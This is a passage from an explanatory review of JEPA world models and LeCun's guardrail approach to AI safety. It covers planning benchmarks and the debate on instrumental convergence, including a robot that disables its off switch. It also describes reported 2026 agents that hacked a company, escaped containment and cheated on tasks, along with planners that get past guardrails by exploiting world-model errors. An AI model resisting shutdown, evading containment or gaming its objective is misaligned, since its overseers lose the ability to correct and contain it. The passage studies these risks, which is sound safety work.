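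On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM. It also did best on a task with a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a simulated robot, and both DINO-WM and PLDM were better at the easiest task, Two-Room, in which a dot has to pass through a door.

The Two-Room result is puzzling because a simple probe could read the dot's position from LeWorldModel's representation almost perfectly. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg may be a poor fit for such a simple world, since it spreads the data over many dimensions when two would be enough. The planner may also contribute to the problem. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners that plan several steps ahead but carry out only the first few before replanning. If such a planner scores plans only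 by the last predicted state, a plan that waits for two steps and then hurries can score as well as one that starts at once, so the robot may wait, replan and then wait again.

The problem went away on Push-T and Two-Room when the planner scored the last state that the robot would actually reach before replanning. Adding up the costs along the way, as LeCun's 2022 formula does, helped across a broader set of tasks. A low success rate can therefore reflect a badly chosen cost rather than a bad world model.

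*Two Actions from One State* (2026) compares three of these models, all run with the same planner, against a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour without planning. It uses 50 test episodes and trains each system three times.

| Method | Two-Room | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 100% | 74% | 78% |
| PLDM | 95% | 74% | 66% |
| DINO-WM | 100% | 75% | 82% |
| LeWorldModel | 86% | 92% | 66% |

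Planning clearly beat imitation only when LeWorldModel was used on Push-T. Imitation is hard to beat here because the recordings mostly show competent behaviour. It would probably do worse if the recordings were poor or the layout changed. Sobal and colleagues found planning more useful than offline RL under those conditions.

Results also vary a lot between studies, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one system is better than another. DINO-WM's success rate on Push-T is 90% in its original paper, 92% in the tests by Maes and colleagues, 75% in *Two Actions from One State*, and 66% in the tests by Terver and colleagues, who averaged over several stages of training. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) pooled 12 sets of 100 episodes for each system and still found that no system was consistently best on the cube task. DINO-WM led LeWorldModel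 by 73.4% to 67.6% with one computing budget but trailed by 58.4% to 60.8% with another.

### Dreamer 4 and Genie 3

The best-known generative world models are used for different purposes. Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, learned a model of Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then trained a policy inside the model with reinforcement learning. In 2025 it became the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in only a small share of attempts. Once trained, the policy acts without using the world model.

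Genie 3, also from Google DeepMind, turns a written description into a scene that a user can explore in real time. DeepMind presented it in August 2025 without a formal paper. It is a simulator rather than an agent, so it has no success rate to compare with LeWorldModel's.

Dreamer 4 has handled far longer tasks than any of the JEPA planners described above, but it had rewards for the task and thousands of hours of relevant recordings. The JEPA planners can pursue a new goal without further training if the goal is close and someone supplies a picture of it. Neither result shows which kind of prediction is better.

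Small controlled experiments are more informative on that point. When Maes and colleagues added pixel reconstruction to LeWorldModel's training objective, its success rate on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. Zhou and colleagues also found that DINO-WM planned worse when its predictor was trained to help reconstruct images. Both comparisons changed only the training objective, and both support LeCun's view that reconstruction wastes capacity, at least in small models and simple scenes.

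Most researchers have nevertheless taken the generative route. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 163 systems published since 2018 and counted 63 diffusion models but only 5 JEPAs. This count understates interest in JEPAs because it leaves out work on representations that doesn't involve actions. Only 6 of the systems surveyed let a user look up the state of an object or a physical quantity while the model is running. A designer who wanted an objective that penalizes reaching over a lit stove would need some access of this kind, whether or not the model was generative.

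### Longer tasks

Most of the tests above use goals close to the starting state. Maes and colleagues, for example, took each goal from the same recording as the starting state, 25 time steps later, so a short route to it always existed.

Distance in representation space can mislead a planner even on a short task. To put a cup on the other side of a box, a robot must first lift it, which can make the scene look less like the goal picture. A planner that looks only a little way ahead will therefore avoid lifting the cup. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) measured the problem by giving V-JEPA 2-AC only the final picture. The model failed to pick up and place a cup in all 50 trials, whereas Assran and colleagues had reported 80% success with three pictures.

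The researchers, several of them at Meta, then added a second world model that predicts in steps of up to a few seconds. It treats a series of movements as one large action, described by four numbers. As in LeCun's hierarchical design, the upper planner's predictions serve as goals for the lower one, and both replan after each movement.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | With two levels | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|---|
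| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% | 68% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% | 36% |
| Open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% | not tested |

π0.5-DROID is a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It had about 77 times as much training data as the planner. However, the planner received a picture of the finished task and the gripper's final position, which is more precise than an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate". The first two columns are the fairer comparison, and they show that the second level made the difference.

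A second level also helped DINO-WM on Push-T, especially when goals were farther away. It raised success from 84% to 89% for goals 25 steps away, and from 17% to 61% for goals 75 steps away.

The hierarchical JEPA of Zhang and colleagues, which improved so much in the ant maze, goes further by giving each level its own representation. In the maze, three levels with separate representations succeeded nearly twice as often as three that shared one. The upper levels dropped detail about the ant's legs because legs move too quickly to predict far ahead. LeCun had hoped for this in 2022, but it happened only where some things changed much faster than others. In the two manipulation tasks, the upper levels discarded little.

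Adding levels can also make planning worse. On Push-T, the three-level system did badly even with the most computing power. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the short recordings, which left it with only 58% of the training examples that the single-level model had. A system that plans over longer periods needs longer recordings, which are harder to collect on real robots.

*Slot-JEPA* (2026) improved planning by organising predictions around objects. In tests with a robot arm, a newer version of V-JEPA 2 succeeded 35.2% of the time overall and never placed an object. Replacing its predictor raised the overall rate to 58.3%, and the full object-based system reached 86.1% overall and 76.7% on placing. This fits Terver and colleagues' finding that encoders that clearly separate objects make planning easier.

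### Pictures of goals and positions of cameras

A picture is an awkward way to state a goal. Someone who wants a tidy kitchen would first have to photograph it tidy, and the robot might then move every chair to its exact position in the photo. *FF-JEPA* needs no picture, but the demonstrations it learns from determine the goal. Assran and colleagues suggest connecting the world model to a language model so that people can give instructions in words. LeCun's planner would then depend on a language model, which he calls a dead end, but only to interpret requests.

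V-JEPA 2-AC is also sensitive to the camera's position, because it has to work out from the image which way the gripper will move when it receives a command. If the camera moves to the opposite side of the table, "left" in the robot's coordinates becomes "right" in the picture. The robot's base would give the model a clue, but it is often out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked for all their experiments. A person can make this correction after watching the arm move once, so the model's knowledge of space is still quite shallow.

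A representation can also leave out something the planner needs. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) calls this "physical representation laziness". SIGReg keeps the representations of different scenes apart but doesn't ensure they contain the physical quantities that matter for a task. Training the encoder to predict these quantities as well improved planning, especially when data were scarce. LeCun had suggested something similar in 2022.

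### Driving

V-JEPA 2-AC learned from about 62 hours of robot video, roughly three times as long as LeCun says a teenager needs to learn to drive. That was enough only for short movements at a table.

A car would also need much faster planning. At 80 km/h it travels about 360 metres in the 16 seconds that V-JEPA 2-AC takes to choose one action. LeWorldModel plans in just under a second, which would reduce the distance to about 20 metres, but it is a tiny model that has never been tested in traffic.

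Other road users are a harder problem because the predictors in these experiments produce only one prediction for each series of actions. Terver and colleagues acknowledge that such a predictor learns the average of the possible futures, and say it worked because their simulations were deterministic. On a road, the predictor would place the car ahead between the two branches of LeCun's fork.

*AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies the architecture to end-to-end driving, in which one trained system turns sensor data into a driving plan. The paper argues that video models can produce realistic video without reliably capturing physical laws, so it is unclear how much they help with planning. That is a reason to try a JEPA for driving, but the robot experiments give little indication of how well it would work.

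### AMI Labs

LeCun co-founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to develop this line of research outside Meta. The company aims to build controllable, safe systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. In March 2026 it raised about $1 billion at a pre-investment valuation of about $3.5 billion. At that time, the best robot results with world models still involved cups, boxes and drawers.

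The hierarchical JEPA, which appeared in October 2026, is an example of AMI's research. All five authors, including LeCun, list the company as an affiliation, and they have released their code. The team tested planning in simulations with a fixed camera and background. They also trained the system on varied Droid recordings, after adding a term that makes it infer which action led from one state to the next. Adding levels again brought its plans closer to what the robot had done, with less computation. But the team compared the plans with recordings and didn't run them on a robot.

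## Why built-in objectives were expected to give control

None of the JEPA planners tested on robots had guardrails, the part of LeCun's design that he expects to make AI safe. He first described guardrails in 2017 and has made stronger claims for them since.

### From instincts to guardrails

In his January 2017 slides, LeCun gave an agent's objective two parts. One was a hard-wired "safeguard", which he compared to an instinct. The other was trainable and would learn to estimate what the agent's human trainers value.

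The trainable part would use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's objective from their behaviour. Suppose a trainer slows down near schools and the agent doesn't. Training raises the penalty for speeding past a school, as the agent did, and lowers the penalty for slowing down, as the trainer did. The agent plans again with the new penalties, and the cycle repeats until its driving resembles the trainer's. LeCun remarked that "for once" he agreed with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about machines with the wrong objectives.

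By 2022 the hard-wired part had become more important. In its February preview of the design, Meta AI listed the violation of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the intrinsic costs. In his June paper, LeCun specified that neither learning nor "external modifications" could change the intrinsic cost. He also suggested a built-in drive for empathy, which would lower the cost when people nearby seem happy. The trainable part now predicted the agent's own future costs instead of its trainers' values. A year later, LeCun's list of unsolved problems included how to learn costs by inverse reinforcement learning.

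In the July 2023 slides, LeCun defined guardrail objectives as immutable terms that "ensure safety". He wrote that minimising cost functions "gives guarantees" and removes the need for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. At Harvard in March 2024, he said systems should be controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning".

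In August 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI something like a mother's care for her child. LeCun wrote in a post, quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*, that systems should be able to act only towards the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails". He called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of this idea, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. His examples of guardrails were submission to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not running people over.

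That year he also compared the risk to that of flying and said that careful engineering would make such systems safe by construction, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because airliners became safe through decades of testing, accidents and regulation. LeCun had pointed out in 2019 that early jetliners lost their wings.

### Safety by design, step by step

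LeCun's argument has four steps.

1. The agent acts only by carrying out plans.
2. Before it acts, its world model predicts the states that each candidate plan would lead to.
3. The guardrails score all of those states, at every level of a hierarchical plan.
4. The agent carries out the plan with the lowest total cost.

The agent never carries out a plan that the guardrails haven't scored, however unusual the task. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this, because the finished network has no separate part that checks each answer against a rule.

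The argument doesn't apply to Mode-1, which skips planning, and it relies on the world model's predictions. Even when those are accurate, the argument shows only that the agent takes its guardrails into account, not that it obeys them.

LeCun's 2023 proposal for a chatbot has a further gap. The planner would search for the representation of an answer, with guardrails for factuality and toxicity. An autoregressive language model, the kind of model LeCun calls uncontrollable, would then turn that representation into words. The guardrails check only the representation, so they don't guarantee that the text the user reads is factual or non-toxic.

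### Penalties and constraints

One of LeCun's rules tells a robot not to swing its arm around near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. Suppose a robot has to carry a knife past someone standing at a counter. The total cost of a plan is

F = T + wG

where T is the time the plan takes in seconds, G is the number of seconds the knife spends within reach of the person, and w is the weight of the guardrail. The table uses w = 20 and compares this penalty with a hard constraint, under which the planner discards any plan with G above zero.

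| Plan | T | G | Cost with a penalty | Cost with a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing the knife past the person | 2 | 1 | 22 | not allowed |
| Wait, if the person leaves soon | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, if the person leaves later | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

With the penalty, the robot waits if that takes 10 seconds, but swings the knife past the person if waiting would take 30, because it scores that delay as worse than the danger. With the constraint, it waits in both cases.

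If w is raised to 1,000, the robot will wait up to 1,002 seconds, or about 17 minutes, rather than swing the knife. A high enough weight can work like a constraint if the cost of delay has a ceiling. But if the ceiling is 100, swinging the knife past the person for a twentieth of a second has a cost of only 52, which is still lower than the cost of a long wait. The designers would therefore also need to add a fixed cost for any violation, however brief.

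Constraints, however, can become impossible to satisfy. If the person walks up to the robot while it is holding the knife, even standing still breaks the rule. The planner then has no permitted plan, so the designers must decide in advance what the robot does in that situation.

Uncertainty makes the choice harder. Suppose each second adds 1 to the cost and an injury adds 1,000. If walking past takes 2 seconds and carries a 1% chance that the person steps into the knife, its average cost is 2 + 10 = 12, so a planner that minimizes average cost would choose it over a 30-second wait. A robot that always planned for the worst case would wait, but it would hardly move around people at all. A workable constraint would limit the probability of injury, perhaps to one in a million. The planner couldn't exceed that limit to save time, but the designers would already have weighed safety against speed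 when they set it.

LeCun's recent statements describe guardrails as constraints, but the formula he published in 2022 adds up weighted penalties. It also counts pleasure as a negative cost, so enough pleasure could outweigh the penalty for a violation. One reason for using penalties is that his preferred planner follows gradients, and a rule that switches abruptly from "allowed" to "forbidden" provides no gradient. Hard limits could be added, since control engineers routinely build them into model-predictive controllers. But the 2022 formula doesn't include them, and without them a system isn't guaranteed to obey its guardrails.

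### The 2019 debate on self-preservation

LeCun has also argued that AI would have few dangerous drives for guardrails to restrain. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and no resulting urge to dominate others. In their view, people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance.

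LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of the same means, such as staying switched on or gaining power, to serve many different goals. Russell replied that a machine could resist being switched off without a survival instinct, because almost any goal would give it a reason to stay on.

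He described a toy environment in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it does so, but the robot can press a button that switches off the person. If the reward for coffee is 1 and there is a 1% chance that the person will intervene, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is the best policy however small the chance of intervention is.

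LeCun answered that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would leave out safeguards. In the toy environment, a penalty of 0.02 for pressing the button is enough, because it reduces the value of pressing it to only 0.98. Zador offered the reassurance that an all-powerful robot could protect itself without killing anyone, for example by putting a force field around its off switch. But a robot penalised only for harming people would choose the force field, which is worth the full 1. Russell replied to Zador that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

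LeCun's other replies vary in strength:

- He said the robot loses its reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single errand, but the agent in his 2022 paper tries to keep its costs low over the long run, so its task never ends.
- He said that instrumental goals are much weaker than hard-wired ones, and cited orangutans, which aren't social and don't seek to dominate. In a planner with a single total cost, however, a subgoal matters exactly as much as the cost it saves. If the person were 90% likely to switch the robot off, pressing the button would be worth 0.9 of a cup of coffee.
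- He said people could attack a dangerous machine physically, or build a specialised machine to defeat it. These are ways to limit the damage after the objectives have failed.
- He said designers need a way to add new terms when unexpected problems appear. This is his best reply, but it conflicts with his later rule against external changes to the intrinsic cost, unless all corrections go into the trainable part.

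Russell then cited Facebook, which had once maximised clicks and later stopped, as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. LeCun thought the episode showed that people notice such mistakes and correct them. Both readings fit, and the disagreement is about whether people would always correct such mistakes in time. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk when human survival was at stake.

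LeCun also said that the AI systems of 2019 weren't autonomous. Developers trained them on an objective, and the systems then did their tasks without consulting it, so they couldn't devise new ways to pursue it. His own 2022 design removes this protection, because its planner consults the objective before every deliberate action. According to an article quoted in the debate, he had told the BBC that nobody would build robots with hunger or a drive for self-preservation. But his design includes some of these drives. It penalizes pain and low energy, and rewards influencing the world.

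Russell's example proves that an ordinary goal can be enough to make a robot resist being switched off, but it doesn't show how often this would happen. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alex Turner complains that nobody in the thread discussed how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that training would produce that policy. Several researchers have since tried to prove general theorems about this, but Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading ones face five challenges. Whether machines would generally seek power is therefore unsettled, though LeCun was wrong to claim originally that a machine without an evolved drive for dominance has no reason to seek control.

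### The rogue agents of 2026

Hinton repeated the warning about subgoals in September 2026. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he says that current systems mainly aim "to achieve whatever goal you give them". By then there were real cases to debate, including one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human direction.

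In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about these incidents. He called them "totally preventable" and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

Bengio had interpreted the same kind of evidence very differently three weeks earlier. He wrote that agents had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. He suggested that trial-and-error training makes agents behave as if they were pursuing whatever was rewarded during training, and that staying in operation and gaining control help achieve almost any goal.

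Better sandboxes might well have prevented the break-in, as LeCun says. But if the agents were only doing what people had asked, the incident supports Russell, because an assigned task was enough to lead them to attack another company. It also weakens LeCun's 2023 answer to the alignment problem, which was to refine objectives by trial and error in sandboxed systems, because that method is only as safe as the sandbox. The incident doesn't test his guardrails, since these agents weren't built to his design.

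LeCun has also become less critical of existing systems. In 2023 he said that language models could not be made non-toxic without a major redesign. In Seoul in October 2026, according to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026), he said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. If fine-tuning is enough to prevent such answers, safety by design is a weaker reason to prefer his architecture.

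### Whether AI should have goals

At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, Bengio said that AI systems should make predictions without having any goals, as his proposed Scientist AI would. LeCun recommended "the exact opposite" in a post quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*. He wants systems that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, within their guardrails. LeCun agrees with Bengio that language models are unsafe, but says this is because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. Bengio also blames imitation, but because people write in pursuit of goals, and a model that imitates them picks up those goals.

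LeCun also argues that no system can do anything useful without an objective. This conflates the objective used to train a system with a goal the system pursues once trained. A weather model is trained to minimise its prediction error, but the finished model produces useful forecasts without pursuing a goal. LeCun's argument is stronger for a robot that has to clean a kitchen, because something must determine which of its possible movements count as progress.

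Small guardrail errors are also much more dangerous in LeCun's design than in Bengio's, because LeCun's planner searches for the plan with the lowest cost, while Bengio's code only checks a proposed output. Suppose a guardrail misclassifies one harmful plan in a thousand as safe. If it checks a single harmful plan, it fails 0.1% of the time. If a planner considers a thousand harmful plans, and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. The planner will choose that plan if it also does best on the task.

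LeCun's design is an agent rather than a tool that waits for instructions. It would act to keep its own costs low, so it might leave a job to recharge its battery without anyone asking. His 2022 paper describes "autonomous intelligent agents" whose behaviour comes from intrinsic objectives. He often calls them assistants, and in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* he says they will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". But a drive to submit is itself a goal, and the agent will pursue whatever goal its designers specified, even if they intended something else. Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the design could lead to controllable AI only if researchers first solve a hard problem with the intrinsic cost.

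## Whether safe objectives can be specified and kept in force

Byrnes's 2023 critique starts from the drives that LeCun lists for the intrinsic cost module, such as one that makes a robot feel "good" when it perceives joy in people nearby. LeCun's paper covers these social drives in a few phrases, and Byrnes asks what code would go into the module. He argues that nobody knows how to write a fixed function that detects joy and still produces good behaviour when a capable planner optimises it.

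### Writing a cost for kindness

Several of the other drives LeCun proposes make an agent harder to control, through instrumental convergence. A robot that dislikes a low battery, for example, has a reason to sweet-talk people into recharging it. Pain and curiosity have similar effects. Byrnes finds problems with two easy fixes. The first is to remove these drives, but an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a goal such as designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives. The second is to treat the agent well, as people would a good employee. This may not be enough, because good employees also have their own motives for being kind, while a sociopath may return kindness only as long as it benefits from doing so. The agent's good behaviour would therefore depend on its social drives.

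LeCun doesn't say how to build these drives, so Byrnes works out a method. People watch video from the robot's camera and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether anyone nearby is joyful, praising the robot or in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the scores, with a negative weight on pain. The designers then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

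Suppose the robot straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, and in their delirium they keep thanking it. The network might score this scene 10 out of 10 for joy, company and praise, and give it the lowest possible score for pain. Byrnes thinks the robot is likely to do something like this, though he doesn't claim it's certain, and he finds nothing in the design to rule it out.

Part of the problem is generalisation. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to predict the scores of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Search makes both tasks harder. A robot whose objective gives high scores to films of happy people might edit the films until some odd texture produces an absurdly high score. A planner that can invent new technology can choose from a huge range of strange plans, and will tend to select any that the critic wrongly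 rates as excellent. Byrnes sees some promise in penalising unfamiliar plans, but says the obvious ways of doing this would also stop the agent from learning and inventing.

Byrnes's argument doesn't prove that every such cost would fail. He had to guess what LeCun meant, and he thinks a solution probably exists, since people are sometimes kind. But he warns that kindness might depend on growing up in a human body and a human community. He disagrees with LeCun mainly about the order of work. He writes that anyone proposing to engineer a new intelligent species would have to work out how to make it care about people before doing anything else.

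### What the cost can read

A commenter correctly replied that the intrinsic cost would read the world model's representations rather than raw video. Byrnes answered that this might help the frozen network generalise but would make labelling harder. If someone feels physically good but is distressed, the right label depends on which of these facts the representation captures, and people can't tell that from a list of numbers.

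He also asked how a fixed cost function could keep working when the representations it takes as input change as the world model learns. Suppose the third number in a representation rises near a flame, and the designers build a heat cost from it. After another month of learning, the seventh number might carry that information instead. The unchanged cost function would then no longer measure heat. LeJEPA's training objective does nothing to prevent this, because rotating the representation doesn't change the objective's value.

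Roman Leventov suggested that extra networks could translate the representations into readable text, though he didn't know how to train them alongside the critic. He also suggested treating "immutable" as "learning very slowly". Developers would revise the cost between versions of the system, and slow down the world model so that the cost and its human overseers could keep up. He thought the model's most abstract levels might have to stay almost unchanged for five years at a time, which would remove much of the adaptability that LeCun wants from a world model. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) freezes the world model before attaching any safety terms, but a frozen model learns nothing new about the world.

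Even a frozen representation may lack information the cost needs. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a safety filter meant to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With a world model trained on ordinary and infrared images, the filter prevented overheating in all 20 trials. With ordinary images alone, it failed 85% of the time. A classifier using only ordinary images was still right 87% of the time, which would have looked reassuring in a routine test. But those images removed only 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80% for infrared.

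In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might be full of rice or empty. A model trained on ordinary images could recognise a spill once it happened but couldn't tell beforehand whether the bottle was full. For over half of the movements that caused a spill, it predicted less than a 20% chance of one. With a touch sensor on the finger, it made this mistake only once. The researchers partly fixed both problems by using extra sensors during training and adjusting the filter to allow for prediction errors, although the robot also became more cautious. To build a guardrail against burns, designers therefore need to know in advance that temperature matters and make sure the model represents it.

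### Errors in the critic

The cost may omit a harm, or it may include one that the system underestimates. In their survey of the field, *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing these cases, because a better world model can't repair an objective that omits a harm. Byrnes's heroin example involves an omission. But even a cost with no omissions can fail to govern behaviour.

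One reason is that the planner looks only a short way ahead and relies on the learned critic for everything later. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) reports that critics in a popular family of planning agents persistently overestimate future reward or, in LeCun's terms, underestimate future cost. The critic is trained on data from the planner's actions but is used to evaluate a separate learned policy that would act differently.

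*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes a remedy: use several critics, and lower the estimated value of a plan's final state when they disagree. Disagreement can reveal uncertainty, but not a mistake that all the critics share. If none of them was trained on fires, they may all rate a smouldering cloth as harmless.

### Reweighting by the configurator

LeCun warned that the configurator could weaken a guardrail by adjusting its weight. If designers trained the configurator to reduce the total cost, it could easily do so by lowering weights rather than avoiding harm. The derivative of a weighted term u × IC(s) with respect to the weight u is IC(s), which is positive near a flame, so training would lower the weight on heat.

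Designers could prevent the configurator from changing the guardrail weights, but some guardrails have to be relaxed for certain tasks. LeCun's examples include a high cost for wielding dangerous tools, and a robot that cooks has to pick up a knife. The configurator could also disable a guardrail without changing its weight, because it controls perception. A robot told to wipe the counter might stop representing the burner next to it.

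### Plans that exploit the world model

Suppose a kitchen robot has to reach a cup 10 centimetres away, and a lit burner is 20 centimetres away in the same direction. Each command takes a second and adds 1 to the cost, while putting the hand in the flame adds 100. The world model predicts that the hand moves 1 centimetre per unit of command. This is correct for small commands, but a single 10-unit command moves the hand 20 centimetres.

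| Plan | Predicted cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two commands of 5 units | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| One command of 10 units | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 100 = 101 |

The planner chooses the single large command. Raising the penalty to a million wouldn't help, because the model predicts that the hand will stay out of the flame. A hard constraint would allow the plan for the same reason. A planner that considered only a few options might never have tried the large command, so in this case a longer search does more harm.

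Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found a similar error in the released version of DINO-WM. In the training data for its wall task, the agent moved two units per unit of action in the pictures but only one in the stored positions. They ran the usual random search and carried out the current plan after every round. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

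In tests of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, including LeWorldModel, seven combinations produced final plans that failed on 14% to 68% of the problems an earlier round had solved. The models' predictions gave almost no warning of these failures. On the wall task, the predicted cost distinguished failed plans from successful ones no better than chance. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped on that task, but not when a robot had to move a cube, because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

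The team's remedy adds a small network that estimates the total movement between two successive predicted states. The planner then penalises plans whose commands don't match that estimate. This raised the final success rate on the wall task from 39% to 76%, close to the 82% the team reached by correcting the training data. The remedy added at most 3.1% to planning time in the main tests, but it did not significantly improve planners that rarely lost a solution.

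These experiments counted missed goals rather than guardrail violations, but the same mechanism could defeat a guardrail. *Stuck in Place* (2026) also notes that frequent replanning can hide the problem. On the wall task, the planner succeeded 88% of the time when it stopped each search early and could try a second plan. Replanning lets a robot try again after missing a doorway, but it can't undo harm such as a burn.

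Cui and colleagues proved an upper bound on how much worse a JEPA planner's choice is, on average, than the best one. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square root of the training error, so planning ten times as far with the same bound would require a training error a hundred times smaller. Because the bound applies to an average, it also gives little assurance against the rare accidents that guardrails are meant to prevent.

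### Policies that stop consulting the cost

Wang and colleagues point out that a policy trained on a model's predictions can retain the model's biases even after it stops using the model. If the kitchen robot had compiled its large command into a policy, it would keep reaching into the flame after engineers corrected the world model.

A policy can also face situations that its training didn't cover. JEPA-Shield tested a large vision-language-action model fine-tuned on recordings of a simulated car being parked. The model parked successfully in every replayed training episode but in only 15.6% of new ones, and 77.1% of the new attempts were unsafe. LeCun's policy would imitate plans rather than recorded demonstrations, but it would also learn by copying actions.

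A separate safety filter could keep a cost in force over such a policy. In the wax experiment, the robot's usual controller acted until the filter predicted that the next action would lead to overheating, and then the filter took over. The filter restores a check, but it depends on a learned critic and on what the representation contains.

### The case for explicit objectives

LeCun's design is still easier for engineers to inspect than one large network. They can read a plan's predicted cost term by term, and see whether a robot avoided the stove because of heat or because of time. Byrnes agrees that this separation matters because, even if the world model and the critic are each a mess of a trillion numbers, engineers know where each is stored, what it does and how it learns. He adds that if people could interpret the critic well enough, they could compare it directly with their intentions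 and wouldn't need a perfect intrinsic cost. Another commenter warned that the module names could be misleading, since the critic and the actor might each learn a partial world model.

Tian and colleagues' results show that inspection has limits. Anyone who looked at the predicted states of a failed plan would have seen the agent reach its goal. The mismatch between the commands and the predicted movements was a better clue to the failure, so inspectors would have to check the model's predictions as well as the objective.

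*AnySafe* (2025) presents a safety filter that lets people change an objective without retraining the world model. While the robot is running, they can give the filter an image of what to avoid. The filter is designed only for images from the world model's training data, so a new kind of hazard might still require new training.

LeCun expects engineers to refine guardrails as they refined aircraft. The work on exploited models fits this pattern, since researchers measured a failure, traced it to bad data and found a simple repair. Byrnes doubts that such repairs will be enough, because making networks robust to deliberately chosen inputs is an unsolved problem. A planner searches for low predicted cost and can keep finding places where the prediction is wrong, whereas bad weather isn't directed at the weakest part of a wing.

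### Agents with limits on cost

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) cites LeCun's architecture and presents an agent that keeps safety costs separate from rewards. Its planner simulates many action sequences. If enough of them have a predicted cost below a limit, it chooses among those by reward. Otherwise, it looks for the lowest cost. This is closer to a hard constraint than to LeCun's weighted sum.

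The team blamed earlier agents' failures partly on inaccurate critics. One version of their planner therefore doesn't use the cost critic. It predicts the cost of a short plan and scales it up to the length of the whole episode, so a cost of 0.1 over 10 steps becomes 10 over 1,000 steps. This avoids the critic's errors, but the planner misses hazards just beyond the end of the plan.

In simulated tasks where robots had to avoid obstacles, SafeDreamer reduced costs almost to zero. One version trained a policy inside the world model and then acted without planning. It earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent with a world model, at a 94.3% lower cost. This is the best evidence here that a policy can remain safe when the cost is no longer used to choose its actions, at least in the environment where it was trained. But SafeDreamer was trained separately for each task and had to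 learn the cost from experience. Its safety also depended heavily on how the world model learned to reconstruct images, which is a problem for LeCun's advice to abandon reconstruction.

Later work has explored other ways to use predictions for safety. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies inside a learned video model so that they can learn to avoid accidents before acting in the real world. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) plans with safety margins in a learned representation. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving a world model's predictions more influence over the actions of agents built on language models didn't steadily make the agents safer, and could reduce the number of tasks they completed.

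JEPA-Shield is the closest test so far of a guardrail in a JEPA planner. It uses a frozen LeWorldModel to park a simulated car or a tractor with a trailer, and compares two kinds of protection. The simpler one adds a large penalty whenever a learned network predicts a collision. The other is a shield that works in four steps.

1. One network converts the world model's predictions into positions, and another marks unsafe areas in the current image.
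2. The team measures the prediction errors on 1,000 recordings kept out of training, and sets a margin wide enough to cover about 95% of them.
3. The shield accepts a plan only as far as every position within the margin is safe and the vehicle could still stop safely.
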